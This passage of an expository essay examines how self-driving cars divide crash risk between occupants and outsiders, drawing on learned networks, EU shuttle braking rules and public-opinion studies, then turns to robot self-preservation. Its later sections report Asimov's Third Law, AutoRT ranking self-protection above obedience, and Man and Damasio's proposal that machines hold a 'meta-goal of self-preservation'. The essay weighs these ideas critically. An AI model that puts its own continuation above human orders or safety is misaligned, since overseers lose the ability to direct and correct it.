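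Dangerous moments are so rare in ordinary traffic that the penalty is close to zero most of the time, and a network trained on random samples would learn little from it. Li and Okhrin therefore replayed the most informative moments more often during training. They trained the network on 1,300 scenes that Waymo had recorded and tested it on 75 new ones.

| Mode | Risk limit | Car's own risk | Others' risk |
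|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Standard | none | 0.082 | 0.398 |

At two of the three limits, the ethical mode was safer for the car itself than the selfish mode. Li and Okhrin conclude that cooperative driving protects the car as well as everyone around it. That may be part of the explanation, but a network fully optimised for the car's own safety would also have adopted any cooperative behaviour that made the car safer. The limit probably matters too, because the car's own risk is usually lower than other people's, so a selfish network can meet the same limit more easily and then has little incentive to improve. The results also vary widely between scenes. At the strictest limit, others' risk in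 ethical mode was 0.071 with a standard deviation of 0.074.

It is unsafe to judge a learned system by its training goal, as a simpler network in the same study shows. At the strictest limit, the network's ethical version put others at more risk (0.213) than its selfish version (0.158).

### Where a weight can hide

A trained network divides risk between people when it drives, but an inspector can't find the weight it gives to the occupants' risk by looking inside it, because none of its millions of numbers is that weight.

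The rewards used in training can affect how a car divides risk. EthicAR's network loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 15 for leaving the road. In standard mode, these penalties are its only incentive to protect anyone. Leaving the road carries the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian, so the network gains nothing by swerving off the road to spare one, even when a collision is certain. If the barrier case counts as leaving the road, such a car would brake towards the pedestrian in both versions. In version one, a planner with a written weight would do that only if the weight were above about 4.1. Penalties like these are meant to help a network learn to stay on the road, and whoever chose them need not have considered occupants at all.

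Many driving networks learn partly by copying recordings of human drivers, so they would also copy any habit of self-protection. If people edge away from lorries and towards cyclists, the network will learn to do the same. A system that spots other cars more reliably than it spots pedestrians at night will also underestimate the danger to pedestrians, in effect giving more weight to its occupants' safety.

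Training for comfort may also bias the software toward occupants. Penalties for jerky driving protect only the people inside the car, as do star ratings, which only passengers give. A network that learns to brake late and gently because passengers prefer it puts their comfort ahead of avoiding a small risk to someone outside, even if its designers gave every life the same weight.

### Measuring a weight that nobody wrote down

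An inspector can instead infer the weight given to occupants from the car's behaviour. One test is to replay an emergency with and without a passenger, but this works only if the network receives information about who is on board. Otherwise, the car will drive the same way in both runs and may still favour whoever is inside.

The lane example offers a way round this. At the position where the car settles, moving it another centimetre towards the cyclist must add as much to the score as it removes. So:

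*w* = risk that one more centimetre adds for outsiders / risk that it removes for occupants

Suppose a car settles 10 cm closer to the cyclist than the middle of its lane. With the figures used earlier, moving another centimetre closer would add about 0.20 billionths to the cyclist's risk and take about 0.10 billionths off the occupant's, so the car is behaving as if *w* were 2. The inspector should also run the scene in mirror image, with the lorry and the cyclist on opposite sides, to cancel out any tendency to keep left or right.

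When an emergency has only two options, the car's choice limits its weight to a range. A car that swerves in version one of the barrier case must have a weight below about 4.1. If it protects its occupant in another scene where the break-even weight is 1.5, its weight is between 1.5 and about 4.1, and more scenes would narrow the range. Geisslinger's survey applied the same logic to people. Each answer to its nine questions ruled out some combinations of the planner's three principles. At least one combination could explain the answers of 80.6% of respondents, compared with about 7% if they had answered at random. An approval authority would also want to know if no single weight could explain a car's choices.

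Tolksdorf and colleagues' recording method could supply the data. Whichever setting controlled the car, their software also calculated the risk from every other point of view. An authority could run a similar independent calculation alongside a learned system over thousands of simulated kilometres, then find the weight that best explained the system's paths. The result would depend on the authority's model of harm, so manufacturers would no doubt dispute it, but the authority could at least apply the same model to every car.

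### A braking rule that already divides risk

European law has already settled one such trade-off in numbers. Hard braking barely troubles a belted passenger but can throw a standing one to the floor. The European Commission's 2022 regulation therefore asks less of driverless shuttles with standing or unbelted passengers when another vehicle cuts in front of them. It sets a minimum time to collision, meaning the time before impact if neither vehicle changes speed. Above that minimum, the automated vehicle has to avoid the crash. The regulation's figures fit this formula:

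minimum time = *v* / 2*β* + *ρ* + *τ* / 2

Here *v* is the speed at which the gap is closing, *β* is the braking the vehicle can use, *ρ* is a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and *τ* is the time the brakes take to reach full force. When another vehicle cuts in, the regulation sets *β* at 6 metres per second squared for vehicles with belted passengers and 2.4 for those with standing or unbelted passengers. If the road user in front is a pedestrian or cyclist, *β* is 6 for both.

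| At a closing speed of 30 km/h | Assumed braking | Minimum time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belted passengers | 6 m/s² | 0.94 s | 7.9 m |
| Standing or unbelted passengers, vehicle cuts in | 2.4 m/s² | 1.90 s | 15.8 m |
| Standing or unbelted passengers, pedestrian or cyclist | 6 m/s² | 0.85 s | 7.1 m |

The regulation lists the first two times, and the third follows from the formula. The third is slightly shorter than the first because the regulation assumes that these vehicles' brakes reach full force sooner.

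If a car cuts in 10 metres ahead at this closing speed, a robotaxi with belted passengers has to avoid hitting it, but a shuttle with standing passengers doesn't. At 7.9 metres, a shuttle that braked at only 2.4 m/s² would hit the car at about 22 km/h. The people in that car bear extra risk so that the shuttle's passengers are less likely to fall. For a pedestrian, the priority is reversed and the passengers bear the extra risk.

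This doesn't necessarily amount to occupant priority. Suppose hard braking gives each standing passenger a 1% chance of serious injury, while gentle braking gives the other driver a 5% chance. With ten people standing, hard braking would cause 0.10 expected injuries and gentle braking 0.05, so even a shuttle that gives everyone's injuries equal weight should brake gently. With one person standing, it should brake hard unless *w* is above 5. The difference between vehicles and pedestrians makes sense in the same way, since the same impact is likely to hurt a pedestrian far more than someone inside a car.

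The regulation assumes the same braking whether one passenger is standing or forty are. It allows vehicles to brake harder than 2.4 m/s² in an emergency, so a manufacturer could make a nearly empty shuttle do so. The non-subordination rule arguably requires this, but the braking figures don't, and the European Commission left them unchanged when it amended the regulation in March 2026. Since a camera can count standing passengers, a later amendment could tie the required braking to their number.

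## What people approve of, what they would buy and what they ride in

A self-driving car protects nobody if people refuse to ride in it. Regulators can set how much weight a car must give its occupants' safety, and engineers can build that into its planner, but people who dislike the result may keep driving themselves. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan studied this risk in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (*Science*, 2016). Most participants approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save many pedestrians, but they were much less keen to buy one.

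### What the 2016 surveys measured

The paper reports six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States between June and November 2015. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and earned 25 cents each. They weren't a representative sample of the country. In every scenario, anyone the car hit or sacrificed was certain to die.

| Survey | Participants | Question | Answer |
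|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save just one pedestrian? | 23% said yes |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy a car that protects its passengers, or one that minimises deaths? | medians of 50 and 19 out of 100 |
| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points do you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | medians of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for buying |
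| 5 | 376 | Should the law require the sacrifice? | average below 50 out of 100 in every version |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a car without such a law, or with one? | medians of 59 and 21 out of 100 |

Only the answers to the first two questions are percentages of people. The rest are ratings or points, which press accounts often turn into percentages. A median of 19 means that half of the participants rated their likelihood of buying the car at 19 or lower, not that 19% would buy it. If five people answered 0, 10, 19, 80 and 90, the median would be 19, although two of the five were keen. The median of 50 for the protective car suggests that participants were lukewarm about self-driving cars of any kind. It doesn't mean that half of them would buy that car.

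The gap also depends on who is in the car. The medians of 50 and 19 come from a scenario in which a family member would die as well. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) adapts the question for language models. In its version, the rider and a family member are crossing a bridge when 20 pedestrians appear ahead, and the car can either run them over or hit a barrier and plunge into the river. According to *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), participants who imagined themselves alone slightly preferred to buy the car that minimised deaths. Most car journeys have only one person aboard, so the family scenario probably exaggerates the problem for everyday travel, though parents may well choose a car with their children in mind.

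The sixth survey is harder to interpret because it compared a car under a law that minimises deaths with one under no such law, so some of the drop from 59 to 21 may be due to dislike of government rules. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap reflected public feeling at the start of a new debate and might not last.

### From ratings to an occupant weight

When all the deaths are certain, a car with one occupant sacrifices that person to save *N* pedestrians if its occupant weight *w* is below *N*. Most participants in the second survey rejected the sacrifice for one pedestrian, but approval was strong when it would save at least five. Most of them therefore seem to place the morally right weight between 1 and 5. A car with *w* = 3 would fit these answers, as would one with *w* = 1 that stayed on course in a tie.

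The usual summary, that people approve of "utilitarian" cars, leaves out this range. In version one of the barrier case, the car swerves at any weight below about 4.1, so nearly every weight in the range leads to the same choice. But in a scene with a break-even weight of 2, participants who all approved of sacrificing one passenger for ten pedestrians could disagree about what the car should do.

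The purchase questions have a similar limitation. They offered a car that minimised deaths or one that protected its passengers even if 10 or 20 other people would die. Nobody could choose a car with *w* = 2. The answers therefore don't show how much priority buyers want, or whether a little would satisfy them.

### Passengers and pedestrians in the Moral Machine

In a much larger study, people judged such crashes as outsiders. Visitors to a website called the Moral Machine saw pairs of possible outcomes and chose the one they preferred. Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed the answers in *Nature* in 2018. They had almost 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries, according to *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*.

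The researchers measured nine preferences. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) explains that the size of each is the difference between two probabilities of being spared. The difference was about 0.10 for pedestrians over passengers, so when the choice was only between the two groups, visitors spared the pedestrians roughly 55% of the time and the passengers 45%. Only the preference for letting the car stay on course was weaker, at about 0.06. The other differences were about 0.12 for women over men, 0.16 for fit people over large people, 0.35 for people crossing legally and for people of higher social status, 0.5 for the young over the old and for more lives over fewer, and nearly 0.6 for humans over pets.

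So visitors leaned towards putting people outside the car first, but the number of deaths mattered about five times as much to them. Participants in *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, a laboratory study of 34 people, also favoured pedestrians over passengers, but favoured saving more lives far more strongly.

This seems to conflict with the 2016 surveys, where only 23% would sacrifice one passenger for one pedestrian. The results may differ partly because saving the pedestrian in those surveys always meant swerving, while in the Moral Machine the passengers sometimes died if the car kept going. Participants' point of view also matters, but apparently less than one might expect. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* covers seven American and Danish studies with more than 12,000 decisions. According to *Self-protective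 and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, participants in those studies who took the passenger's view were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than those who took the pedestrian's, but most people who took the passenger's view still chose to sacrifice the passenger.

### Buyers who might also be pedestrians

The strongest challenge to the 2016 result comes from Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*. They noticed that Bonnefon and colleagues had asked people to imagine being in the car but never in the road. In their first experiment, 300 people read about a car that could kill its one passenger or ten pedestrians. Some read that they were the passenger, and others that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians. Everyone then divided £50,000 between a car that would swerve and one that would stay on course.

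Participants who were only the passenger put about £20,000 into the swerving car and £30,000 into the other, which fits the 2016 result. Those who might be either put about £40,000 into the swerving car and £10,000 into the other. A second experiment with 300 new participants gave nearly the same result: those who were only the passenger put about £22,000 into the swerving car, and those who might be either put in about £39,000. Because participants had to spend the whole budget, these amounts don't show that anyone wanted a self-driving car at all. Martin and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment about buying and riding, in which people who saw both sides again favoured the swerving car.

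A few extra words about pedestrians thus reversed which car people preferred. But they don't remove the incentive that Bonnefon and colleagues described. Someone who buys the swerving car gains almost nothing from it as a pedestrian, because the cars that might hit them belong to other people. A purely selfish buyer would still want a protective car for themselves and swerving cars for everyone else. The experiment seems to measure which rule people want for all cars. That makes it more relevant to legislation, and to robotaxis, since a passenger who gets out and crosses the street may be in the path of another car from the same fleet.

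Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested whether reasoning behind a veil of ignorance affects the views people hold once the veil is removed. Participants first imagined an equal chance of being any of ten people, one in the car and nine in the road. If the law made the car swerve, they had a 1 in 10 chance of dying, and if it made the car stay on course, a 9 in 10 chance. They had to choose between the two purely out of self-interest. Then, with the veil removed, they said what the policy should be, and they were more likely to favour saving the greater number than people who hadn't done the exercise.

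Martin and colleagues object that the instructions induced selfishness and that swerving was the safer choice. That is true of the first answer, but the second is more interesting because self-interest no longer favoured either policy. Huang and colleagues also found that neither practice with probabilities nor ordinary perspective-taking could explain the change. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno et al., 2023) compared versions of the exercise based on Rawls and Harsanyi, and found that the effect seemed to depend on the order in which people received the information. Participants were also less willing to minimise deaths when they were involved themselves.

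### How people divide small risks

In all these experiments, someone is certain to die. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked people in Germany about a situation closer to ordinary driving. Each participant moved a self-driving car sideways on a screen between two other road users. A collision was very unlikely, but would kill everyone in both vehicles. The overall risk of a collision was lowest in the middle position.

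Participants tended to move the self-driving car away from the vehicle with more people in it, and did so to a similar extent whether the car was empty or they imagined themselves inside it. They seem to have known that this made them less safe. In a follow-up, 51 people asked to find the safest position for themselves put the car, on average, almost exactly in the middle.

A calculation shows what this implies about the occupant weight. Suppose there are five people in the car on the left and one in the car on the right. If the self-driving car is empty, a collision on the left kills five people and one on the right kills one. With an occupant, the weighted losses are 5 + *w* and 1 + *w*, which gives a ratio of 3 to 1 at equal weight. If risk changes exponentially with distance, as in the example of the lorry and the cyclist, the best shift away from the middle is proportional to the logarithm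 of this ratio:

shift with an occupant / shift when empty = log[(5 + *w*) / (1 + *w*)] / log 5

This is about 0.68 at *w* = 1 and 0.19 at *w* = 10. It is zero under absolute occupant priority, because someone who cared only about their own life would stay in the middle. In Krügel and Uhl's regressions, the trend with a participant inside was 0.87 times as steep as with an empty car. The margin of error is too wide to distinguish equal weight from a mild priority in either direction, but a weight of 10 fits the results poorly.

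People may find it easier to be generous when the extra risk is tiny, so the result is better evidence about where a car should drive in its lane than about what it should do in an emergency. The task was also fairly difficult, since only 1,807 of 4,104 people answered both comprehension questions correctly and could take part. But the general pattern isn't peculiar to Germany. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025), almost 11,000 people in eight countries divided traffic risks in very similar ways, and the vast majority didn't simply minimise the chance of an accident.

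*Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* reports four experiments that provide a more direct measure. In one, participants saw a given risk to the driver and stated how high the pedestrians' risk would have to be before the car should sacrifice the driver's safety. Their answers rose roughly linearly with the driver's risk, with a slope below one, so they would accept a higher risk for the driver than for each pedestrian. With five pedestrians, as in the first experiment, equal weight would give a slope of 0.2, and a slope of one would mean *w* = 5. The result therefore suggests a weight below 5, much like the 2016 surveys, and is consistent with some occupant priority.

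### The adoption argument

Bonnefon and colleagues concluded from their surveys that a law requiring self-driving cars to minimise deaths might delay their adoption so much that it caused more deaths than it prevented. By the same reasoning, Nyholm points out that giving occupants priority could save lives by getting more people into self-driving cars.

Take the invented death rates from the earlier example of that argument, scaled to 10 per billion miles for human drivers, 2 for equal-weight cars and 2.2 for occupant-priority cars. If self-driving cars account for a share *s* of all miles, deaths per billion miles are:

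- with equal weight: 10 − 8*s*
- with occupant priority: 10 − 7.8*s*

Whether priority saves lives overall depends entirely on how it affects uptake. It saves lives if cars with the rule reach a share more than 8 / 7.8 times the share that equal-weight cars would have reached, an increase of only about 2.6%. If the rule has no effect on uptake, it adds 0.2 deaths for every billion miles that the cars drive. If it puts people off, as the outcry over von Hugo's interview suggests it might, it leads to more deaths both because of that higher death rate and because fewer people use the cars.

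The total also doesn't show who benefits. Suppose the 10 deaths per billion miles with human drivers are split evenly between occupants and people outside the car. Equal-weight cars kill 0.8 occupants and 1.2 outsiders per billion miles, and occupant-priority cars kill 0.6 and 1.6. Every billion miles switched to self-driving then saves 3.8 outsiders under equal weight but only 3.4 under priority. Priority would have to raise uptake by more than about 12% to save more outsiders than equal weight does. If it raised uptake by between 2.6% and 12%, fewer people would die overall than under equal weight, but more outsiders would die.

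These figures give a selfish person little reason to hold out for priority. Someone who travels 10,000 miles a year alone would cut their yearly risk of death by 42 in a million by switching from driving to an equal-weight car. Priority would cut it by only another 2 in a million. Anyone who kept driving because the car didn't offer priority would give up the larger reduction for lack of the smaller one, which supports Berkey's view that well-informed buyers would accept equal treatment. But people may not compare the risks this way. Bonnefon and colleagues expected rare but emotionally striking dilemmas to disproportionately influence decisions about self-driving cars.

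### What robotaxi passengers have shown

Nobody could hail a driverless taxi in 2015, but many people do now. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo more than tripled its yearly volume to 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 American cities by the end of October 2026. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses state data showing 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier.

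Waymo doesn't appear to publish an occupant weight, so these passengers ride without any promise that the car will put them first. Some may even expect it to minimise deaths instead, as 67% of participants in the first of the 2016 surveys thought self-driving cars would be programmed to do. Occupant priority is therefore not necessary for rapid growth. That weakens the fear that requiring equal weight would stop people from using the cars, although hailing a taxi is a smaller commitment than buying a family car.

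A promise to protect occupants first could still increase ridership by 2.6%, but nobody could detect that in the ridership figures because other causes produce much larger changes. Weekly rides in California averaged about 9% less in July and August than in June, then jumped by roughly 24% in September. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with a pause in motorway driving. Growth of 50% a year would also produce a 2.6% increase in about three weeks.

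Robotaxis also drive without passengers, which changes the calculation. Waymo's cars were empty for 47.9% of their miles in California between July and September 2026, so each passenger mile took about 1.9 miles of driving. If robotaxis replaced private cars, and giving occupants priority added deaths only when someone was aboard, uptake would have to rise by about 3.4% instead of 2.6%, using the invented death rates above.

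A company could measure the effect on uptake directly by telling a random half of its new users, before a launch, that its cars give everyone equal weight, telling the other half nothing, and comparing how many in each group take a ride. If half of new users normally ride, detecting a 2.6% difference would take about 23,000 people in each group. That seems feasible, since Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that tens of thousands of people signed up before Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The company could test a promise to protect occupants first only if it made that promise to users and intended to keep it.

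Surveys of people's reasons also give the adoption argument little support. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of Americans said they would not ride in a driverless vehicle. Of those, 42% mentioned a lack of trust or an unwillingness to give up control, and 30% mentioned safety. Among people who would ride, the most common reason was curiosity about the experience. Few Americans had seen a driverless car by then, but distrust has lasted. The American Automobile Association reported in 2025 that only 13% of drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them.

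Some of the people who didn't want to give up control may have feared that a car would sacrifice them, but they may equally have objected to a machine making such a decision at all. Changing how much weight the car gives its occupants' safety would not satisfy that second objection. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) report two Chinese experiments, with 254 and 269 participants, in which people preferred to leave the decision to a human driver, whether the dilemma involved sacrificing a pedestrian or the driver.

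Waymo's offers to frequent passengers are about convenience. *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) lists faster matching with a car, free cancellations and 10% credits. This is weak evidence about what passengers want, because after Mercedes's experience companies would be reluctant to advertise that they put customers' lives first.

### What survey answers can justify

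Surveys are a good way to test factual claims about public opinion. If a manufacturer claims that nobody would accept a car that might sacrifice its passenger, the 2016 surveys and later experiments are good evidence that this is false. Regulators can also use surveys to predict when a rule will surprise people. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a study in which participants wanted a self-driving car to stay in its lane and brake by default, even when that didn't lead to the best outcome. A car that swerved into a barrier in version one might therefore cause an outcry even if it saved lives on average.

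It is much harder to infer what a car should do from what people prefer. Visitors to the Moral Machine favoured people of higher social status over people of lower status by about 0.35, more than three times their preference for pedestrians over passengers. German and EU law forbid cars to choose on such grounds, and few philosophers would defend doing so. Anyone who cites the preference for pedestrians as a reason for outsider priority has to give a moral argument for why the stronger preference for high status doesn't count, and the case for outsider priority will then depend mostly on that argument.

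Answers that change with the wording are also a weak basis for setting a number in a car's planner. Martin and colleagues shifted about £20,000 of a £50,000 budget from one car to the other by mentioning that the buyer might be a pedestrian. Their wording is arguably fairer, but only because it reminds people of something true and relevant, not because more people would give that answer on an ordinary day. More realistic experiments may help. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review from December 2025, argues that engineers could rely more on judgements people make in a simulated scene than on answers to a written question, although people wearing a headset still don't expect to die.

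*Goodness behind a wheel*, a study from September 2026, mentions a "hybrid" approach that combines ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement. This seems sensible where moral arguments rule out strong priority for either side but leave a range of acceptable weights, say from 0.8 to 1. A well-designed survey could reasonably help to choose a weight within that range. The sample would have to be more representative than the one Geisslinger used to set his planner's weights, and include people who never ride in cars, because passengers can accept a risk for themselves but not on a pedestrian's behalf.

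## Reasons to make a machine protect itself

An empty robotaxi has no occupants to protect, but its owner still wants it to avoid damage. Many robots have some protection for their hardware for this reason, and a few neuroscientists want to go much further and make staying intact a machine's most basic goal. Both ideas concern the machine's survival, not its occupants', and both involve protection that people design. A machine may also come to protect itself without anyone intending it.

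### The Third Law

The best-known rule on machine self-preservation comes from Isaac Asimov's short story *Runaround* (1942), in which robots follow three laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others.

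In the plot, however, the laws are weighed against each other. Two men on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that keeps them alive, and one of them casually tells a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool. Speedy is "as expensive as a battleship", so its makers have strengthened the Third Law in its brain. Gas near the pool corrodes iron, and the danger grows as the robot gets closer. At a certain distance, the strengthened rule of self-preservation exactly cancels the weak order, and Speedy circles the pool for hours.

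A little arithmetic reproduces the circle. Suppose the danger pushes the robot away with strength *S* at the edge of the pool, and the push halves with every 100 metres. The order pulls it in with a constant strength *R*. The two balance at:

distance = 100 × log₂(*S* / *R*) metres

If *S* is eight times *R*, the robot stops 300 metres away. Doubling the danger moves it back to 400 metres, and doubling the strength of the order only brings it in to 200. The men try increasing the danger by using oxalic acid to produce more of the gas. Speedy retreats, then drifts back as the gas disperses. They finally succeed through the First Law, when one of them walks out into the lethal sunlight and the danger to him outweighs everything else in the robot's brain.

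An absolute ranking would have prevented the circling, but Speedy would have walked into the gas on a casual order that the men might have withdrawn if they had known about the danger. Weights at least let a robot respond differently to a whim and an emergency. Neither arrangement makes the robot take the obvious step of going back, reporting the gas and letting the men decide whether the selenium is worth the risk.

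### Handing over control

In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) propose replacing Asimov's Third Law with one that gives a robot "sufficient situated autonomy to protect its own existence", meaning enough freedom to act by itself in its circumstances, provided that control passes smoothly to other agents, usually people. Their other two laws make the people who deploy a robot responsible for its safety and require the robot to respond to people in ways that suit their roles.

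Murphy and Woods thought robots needed some self-protection because people often can't protect them in time. The operator of a bomb-disposal robot works from a distance, with a poor display and a delayed signal, and may be tired or distracted. If the signal delay and the operator's reaction time add up to two seconds, a robot moving at one metre per second travels two metres before it stops, enough to take it over a ledge. Murphy and Woods compare relying on the operator to making an astronaut ask mission control for permission to duck.

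Since the 1960s engineers have known how to build "guarded motion", in which a person drives but the software blocks dangerous moves unless the person explicitly orders them. Murphy and Woods were puzzled that a cheap Roomba vacuum cleaner could detect stairs while many expensive robots had no such protection. They blamed the cost of the extra sensors and customers who were too confident that nothing would go wrong.

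Self-protection of this kind is a default that people can override. As Woods explains in *Want responsible robotics?* (2009), a news release from Ohio State University, a robot shouldn't drive off a ledge unless a human needs it to. But Murphy and Woods also accept that the person in charge may not always have complete control. Some aircraft software, for example, overrules a pilot when there is no time to discuss it. That seems reasonable for a reflex lasting half a second, but much less so for a refusal that lasts until the robot decides it is safe. The robot also has to hand over control early enough for the person to act. If it waits until it is at the edge of a cliff, it technically complies with the law, but the person can do very little.

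Some real robots have followed a different order of priorities. *AutoRT* (2024), which describes a Google DeepMind system for directing many robots at once, puts self-protection above obedience, reasoning that people's requests were more likely to endanger the robots than the robots were to endanger people. This makes sense for a one-armed robot that shouldn't lift anything heavier than a book and so should decline a request to move a couch.

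However, *AutoRT* also drops the First Law's ban on harm through inaction. Together, the two changes mean that a robot must protect itself even when someone will die without its help, as long as the robot doesn't injure them itself. The rescue on Mercury would fail under these rules, because Speedy would no longer give any weight to the man's danger. This hardly matters for robots that tidy desks, but it would be a bad rule for a machine strong enough to pull somebody out of a fire.

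### Falls, flat batteries and how to price them

The usual engineering reasons for self-protection are money and reliability. A full-size humanoid robot weighs 30 to 80 kg, and according to *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a single uncontrolled fall can wreck its sensors and motors and disable the whole machine. People have soft bodies that heal, and they can sacrifice a wrist to save their head. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lyu and Wang, 2025) points out that a commercial robot has no joint it can sacrifice this way, since a break in any of them means it must stop work and wait for repair. Protecting the robot can also protect people, because a toppling robot may land on someone, and a delivery robot with a flat battery is an obstacle in a hospital corridor.

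*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a general way to put this into software. Engineers choose internal variables such as battery charge or motor temperature, give each a preferred range, and add a cost for leaving it. In its simplest form:

reward = value of the task − *λ* × (total distance outside the preferred ranges)

The number *λ* sets how much the machine's condition matters relative to its work. It is separate from the occupant weight, which weighs the car's occupants against other people.

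Engineers can also use a fixed limit. Suppose a robot uses 1% of its battery per minute and is always eight minutes from its charger, so it needs 8% to get back. If it keeps a further 2% in reserve, it can stay out for 90 minutes before turning round, but a three-minute detour on the way back will strand it. If it keeps 50% in reserve, it will almost never run flat, but it has to turn round after 42 minutes.

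Meng and colleagues give a more detailed example, for a humanoid called the Unitree G1. A small neural network monitors the robot as it walks and predicts whether a fall has become unavoidable. If so, a second program takes over and tries to fall with as little damage as possible. The researchers trained that program in simulation by penalising it for impacts, for forces inside the joints and for overloading the motors. Leaving out some details, the penalty for impacts is:

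impact penalty = average of (sensitivity × excess force) + *α* × largest (sensitivity × excess force)

Excess force is the force on a body part beyond the part's own weight, and *α* sets how much the worst single blow counts. The sensitivity of each part depends on what it costs to replace and how much the robot needs it. It is 1,000 for fragile parts such as the head and hands, 1 for parts such as the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows, so one newton on the head counts as much as 2,000 on the torso. Geisslinger's planner for cars also combines an average with a worst case, but applies them to people.

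The robot learned to roll and spread the impact of a fall. Compared with unprotected falls, peak contact forces dropped by 68.3% and peak joint torques by 78.4%, and the robot avoided 99.3% of collisions involving fragile parts. The reward covers damage to the hardware and the quality of the robot's movements, but not harm to people nearby. A robot trained this way would roll into a child's legs if that protected its head, so anyone using it outside a laboratory would need to add people's safety to the reward.

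### When the weight is wrong

A robot with too little self-protection can damage itself more in a fall than one that just holds a fixed pose. Shi and colleagues tested an ordinary walking program that had some training in resisting pushes but none in falling. A robot running this program hit the ground harder than one that held its default pose, apparently because its movements to stay upright made the fall worse. A robot that went completely limp did even worse.

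Rewarding a specific protective movement can also lead to damage. When Shi and colleagues rewarded the robot for bracing with its arms, it learned to push them out straight against the ground, which would probably have broken the joints of a real robot. They got better results by penalising damage and letting the robot find its own way to fall, which was with its arms bent into a triangle.

Too much self-protection makes a robot useless. Suppose an hour's work is worth $50 and has a 0.5% chance of causing a fall that would cost $4,000 to repair. The expected damage is $20, so the robot should work. If engineers set the penalty for a fall above $10,000, perhaps because they are worried about an expensive prototype, the expected penalty exceeds $50 and the robot does best by standing still.

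Meng and colleagues largely avoid this by keeping the protective program inactive until a fall is unavoidable, so it can't discourage the robot from walking. The risk is then that the predictor triggers the program too readily, throwing down a robot that could have recovered, or too late to protect anything. They trained the predictor to treat only the last tenth of a second before impact as a fall, and earlier wobbles as safe. They report false alarms in fewer than 0.1% of cases. This presumably doesn't mean 0.1% of individual checks, because a robot that checked its balance 50 times a second would then throw itself down about every 20 seconds.

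At worst, giving damage to the machine a high weight endangers people. In the barrier case, a large enough penalty for wrecked bodywork made even an equal-weight car brake towards the pedestrian. Engineers can prevent this by considering damage to the machine only when choosing between options that are about equally safe for people, but they would have to define "about equally".

### A machine with something to lose

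The reasons so far present self-protection as a way to save money. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) make the more ambitious argument that an intelligent machine should have its own "meta-goal of self-preservation", as living things do.

Their argument starts from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps conditions such as its temperature and chemistry within the limits it needs to live. In their view, an animal's mind registers the state of its body through feelings such as hunger and pain, which push the animal to act. Today's robots have no use for feelings because people keep them charged and repaired. A machine that had to keep itself within safe limits would need some signal that did the same job. It might then find its own ways to handle dangers that no programmer had foreseen. Science News' *A will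 to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their hope that such a robot "might creatively solve the challenges that it encounters".

The body matters to this argument because a metal robot can ignore small injuries, while one made of soft material full of sensors could detect a cut in its skin and start to repair it. Man and Damasio expect machines like this to show equivalents of feeling and to work better across a range of environments. A machine could easily work better in this way without showing any equivalent of feeling.

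### Does vulnerability make a network more adaptable?

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested the prediction about adaptability on a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The network's learning rate, which controls how much it changes after each example, stood in for a body it had to look after. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise the rate and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. At regular intervals, the network tried the new rate on images it had recently seen, and kept that rate only if it gave better results than the old one.

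The researchers then kept swapping the labels of two digits, so that every 0 might suddenly count as a "nine". An ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating one when there were no swaps, and it stayed slightly ahead up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or about one every 100 images, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, while the self-regulating one kept improving.

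Man and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two simple sets of images and didn't compare their network with standard methods for adjusting learning rates. The missing comparison is a serious gap, because the benefit may come from the adjustable rate rather than the network's vulnerability. A plain tuning program that tried both a higher and a lower rate each time would have more options than this network, which can try a higher rate only when it classifies an image as a high digit.

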